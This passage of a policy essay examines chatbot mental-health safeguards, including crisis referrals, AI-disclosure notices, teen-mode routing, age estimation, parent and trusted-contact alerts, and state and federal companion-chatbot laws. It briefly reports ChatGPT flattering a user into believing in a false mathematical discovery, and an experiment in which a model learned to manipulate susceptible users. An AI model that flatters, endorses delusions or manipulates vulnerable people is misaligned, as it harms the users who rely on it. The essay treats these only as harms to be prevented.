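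The result could still mislead, because if a safeguard made people less willing to confide in ChatGPT, signs of suicidal intent would become less common in their messages even if they felt no better. Researchers would need a second measure, such as a survey or, with users' consent, hospital records. Comparing all users before and after a launch would give weaker evidence than a trial, because the model, the users and the news also change over that time.

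California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, will produce some public data. The Decoder reports that companies must share their suicide and self-harm protocols with the state's health department, along with statistics on their use. A count of crisis referrals could rise because more users were in distress, detection had improved or false alarms had increased. The count also would not measure how many people the referrals helped.

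### Notices and break reminders

New York requires operators of companion chatbots to notify users that the chatbot isn't human, and operators that don't can face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

The notice that repeats every three hours reaches only people who talk for a very long time. Like Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, it applies to everyone but mainly affects heavy users. In Fang and colleagues' trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. But long sessions may be a poor guide to susceptibility. Buck and Maheux found that young adults with more symptoms of psychosis used AI more often than others, but not clearly for longer at a time. Someone who had six half-hour conversations in a day could spend three hours with a chatbot without getting a second notice.

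Telling people that they are talking to an AI also corrects only one kind of mistake. It might help a child who thinks a character is a real person, but Allan Brooks knew that he was talking to ChatGPT. He wrongly believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. To address this, a notice would have had to say that the assistant might be wrong about the discovery. Training the model not to endorse the discovery would have been better still.

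Break reminders are meant to interrupt long sessions. ChatGPT may suggest a break to any user after extended use, and the teen version has its own reminders. Washington State will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Reminders impose little burden, but users can ignore them. Time limits are more forceful. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, even giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness only slightly. Those participants were adults who stopped completely, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of limiting teenagers to a set number of minutes.

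### Sending some users to a different model or version

ChatGPT moves some sensitive conversations to a model that OpenAI considers safer. According to *OpenAI adds parental controls and expert guidance to ChatGPT*, OpenAI originally planned to use models that reason before replying when the system detected acute distress. A user flagged by mistake gets a different model's answer, which is a small burden compared with a call to the police. The benefit is unknown because OpenAI's estimates combine the effects of the new model with those of its other safeguards.

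The teen version changes much more. ChatGPT places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual and romantic role-play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

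The age estimate can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for months may be moved into the teen version. When the estimate is uncertain or the system has too little information, OpenAI defaults to the more protective teen version. This catches more minors but also misclassifies more adults. Those adults can keep using ChatGPT, but it might no longer help a novelist with a violent scene.

An adult can reverse the mistake by proving their age to an outside company, Persona, after which OpenAI stops estimating it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and that OpenAI never receives it. These steps limit the harm, but the person must still trust another company with a photograph of their face. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has called its approach "a privacy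 compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

Adults may also gain from age estimation because, OpenAI says, it lets the company treat them like adults. If ChatGPT couldn't tell teenagers from adults, protecting teenagers would mean restricting everyone. But the more freedom the adult version allows, the more dangerous it is to mistake a teenager for an adult. The cutoff should therefore depend on how much the two versions differ as well as on the number of errors.

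### Alerting a parent or friend

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. They can then receive alerts in serious cases and block use during chosen hours, although this block is off by default. Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI sends an alert. Parents learn the general type of concern but can't read the conversation.

ChatGPT's safety alerts depend on a link between the parent's and teenager's accounts, which either person can end at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent but stops sending safety alerts. OpenAI also can't alert the parents of teenagers who never link an account. Even on linked accounts, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers triggered no alerts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says alerts can take up to a few hours to become available after linking, which might explain some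 of these failures if the testers started immediately.

Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
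3. Trained reviewers look at the case, ideally within an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason for concern and a link to advice, but no transcript.

Because the feature is optional, its reach depends mostly on how many people at risk turn it on. If a tenth of them had a contact who accepted, and the detector and reviewers caught 70 percent of serious cases, alerts would go out for 7 percent of people at risk. Even if each alert halved that person's risk, total harm would fall by at most 3.5 percent. People who hide their distress from everyone they know, as Sophie Rottenberg did, may be among the least likely to name a contact.

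Turning alerts on for everyone would reach more people but could lead some to stop disclosing their distress. Suppose that 100 users in crisis confide in an assistant, and that 10 would get help if it only gave them a crisis line number, while 20 would get help if it sent an alert. If more than half kept quiet to avoid the alert, fewer than 10 would get help. OpenAI reduces this risk for adults by making alerts optional, warning the user first and withholding the transcript. The same safeguards may be enough for a teenager with a supportive parent. But a teenager whose parent is the source of the distress might reasonably stay silent, and an alert could put that teenager in danger.

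An alert also reveals something stigmatizing about the user, and it may be wrong. Human review makes mistakes less likely, but a stranger then reads part of a private conversation. The case for accepting these drawbacks is stronger when the user chose the feature in advance. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, might want a friend to know about a crisis even if they would object during it. ChatGPT lets users remove their contact at any time, including during a crisis, which puts what they want in the moment ahead of what they wanted when they were well. One compromise would delay removal by a day, if the user had agreed to this when they turned the feature on.

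### Whom the laws protect

In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the laws that 12 American states had passed by September. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Ten also had extra rules for minors. The table includes some of these laws, two later ones, a federal bill and the European Union's AI Act:

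| Measure | All users | Minors | People in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law (2025) | Notice at the start and every three hours | No extra rules | Detection of suicidal thoughts and referral |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Disclosure if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | Break reminders every three hours, limits on sexual content | Referral to crisis services |
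| Washington HB 2225 (takes effect 2027) | Chatbots may not claim to be human | Hourly reminders | Protocols for suicidal thoughts and eating disorders |
| California SB 1119 (2026) | Safety plans for chatbots | Time limits | Mental health resources, alerts to parents |
| New York's October 2026 law (takes effect 2027) | Age checks | Ban on 12 kinds of unsafe feature | None |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Age checks, notice that the chatbot isn't human | Ban on AI companions | None |
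| EU AI Act (2024) | Disclosure unless it is obvious | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age | None |

The crisis rules are mostly indicated prevention, since they depend on someone expressing suicidal thoughts. New York's 2025 law requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address these thoughts (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). This gives operators some flexibility, and a model that gives a hotline number and then carries on as before might comply. Oregon will go further by requiring operators to use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot intervenes further if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Given DistressBench's findings about incomplete help, this second step seems worth requiring.

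Most of the rules for minors apply only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, so an operator that learns less about its users may have fewer duties. Colorado and Georgia address this by requiring commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, but in Georgia the effort required depends on the risk of access to sexually explicit content. New York's October law goes further and requires several methods of checking age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at least one of these methods must work without a government ID, and that companies must delete the age data afterwards.

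The same law bans chatbots from telling minors that they have emotions or a real relationship with them, and from using flattery or encouraging secrecy. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." For example, telling a student that an essay is good might count as flattery, so a cautious company might stop its model from encouraging students at all. A rule against only undeserved praise would be better, but harder to enforce.

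Connecticut's law could be stricter in practice. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A general language model is capable of almost any kind of conversation, so if a court read "capable" literally, companies might be able to offer minors few companion chatbots. California legislation signed in September instead requires developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. An audit could test the model separately for different types of user and report differences that average scores leave out.

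None of the state laws in the comparison singles out adults with a psychiatric diagnosis. This avoids stigma, and companies don't have to find out who has one, but these adults get only the general protections unless they say something that reveals a crisis. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Because the ban applies to a system's effect as well as its purpose, it could cover a model that learned to manipulate susceptible users without anyone intending it, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, although someone would first have to detect the manipulation.

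At the end of April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for the GUARD Act. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

### Who bears the cost

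The GUARD Act would require every chatbot to verify its users' ages, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. If a tenth of users are minors, nine adults would have to prove their age for each minor identified. Age estimation spares most adults this step but misses some minors. Whether verification or estimation is better depends partly on what information the company collects and how long it keeps it. A selfie deleted within a week is a smaller burden than a permanent record linking a person's ID to their conversations.

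Adults could fairly object to giving up a useful product because it harms a few other people. That objection is stronger against a time limit for everyone, which would interrupt people writing software, than against stopping models from confirming delusions, since few people lose anything by that. New York bans flattery only for minors, but flattery also harmed Brooks, who was 47. Applying the ban to adults would protect people like him, but it would also restrict those who enjoy an affectionate companion and come to no harm.

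A company could make the less flattering model the default and let adults choose a warmer one. Users would keep the choice, but those who switch may include many of the people flattery harms most. To limit the most dangerous behavior for everyone, the company could let adults change the assistant's tone but design every version not to endorse delusions or encourage isolation.

Banning companions for minors raises a different fairness problem, because some users who lose access may have little other support. In some experiments AI companions relieved loneliness, and the Danish psychiatric records included almost as many patients whom chatbots might have helped as patients whose symptoms chatbots may have contributed to. This evidence is a reason to offer an alternative to a banned product, though it doesn't establish that companions help lonely teenagers overall. Restricting particular features,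 as New York does, keeps more of the benefit than a complete ban.

People may also respond to a restriction by moving to a less protective service. In DistressBench, the weakest model met only 41 percent of the weighted criteria, less than half the best model's share. If a safeguard halves the risk for users who stay, but users who leave face three times their original risk, total harm rises when more than 20 percent leave. This threshold could matter more for susceptible users than for users overall, since a company might lose only 2 percent of its users but a quarter of those it most wanted to protect.

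Users have less reason to switch providers to avoid safeguards when a rule covers every provider, but the existing laws leave gaps. Most of the 12 state laws apply only to chatbots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship over several conversations, and all except Hawaii's make exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses. Someone determined to avoid safeguards can also run an open model on their own computer. Changes that users hardly notice, such as training a model to question a delusion gently, are less likely to drive them away than a lockout or an alert to a parent.
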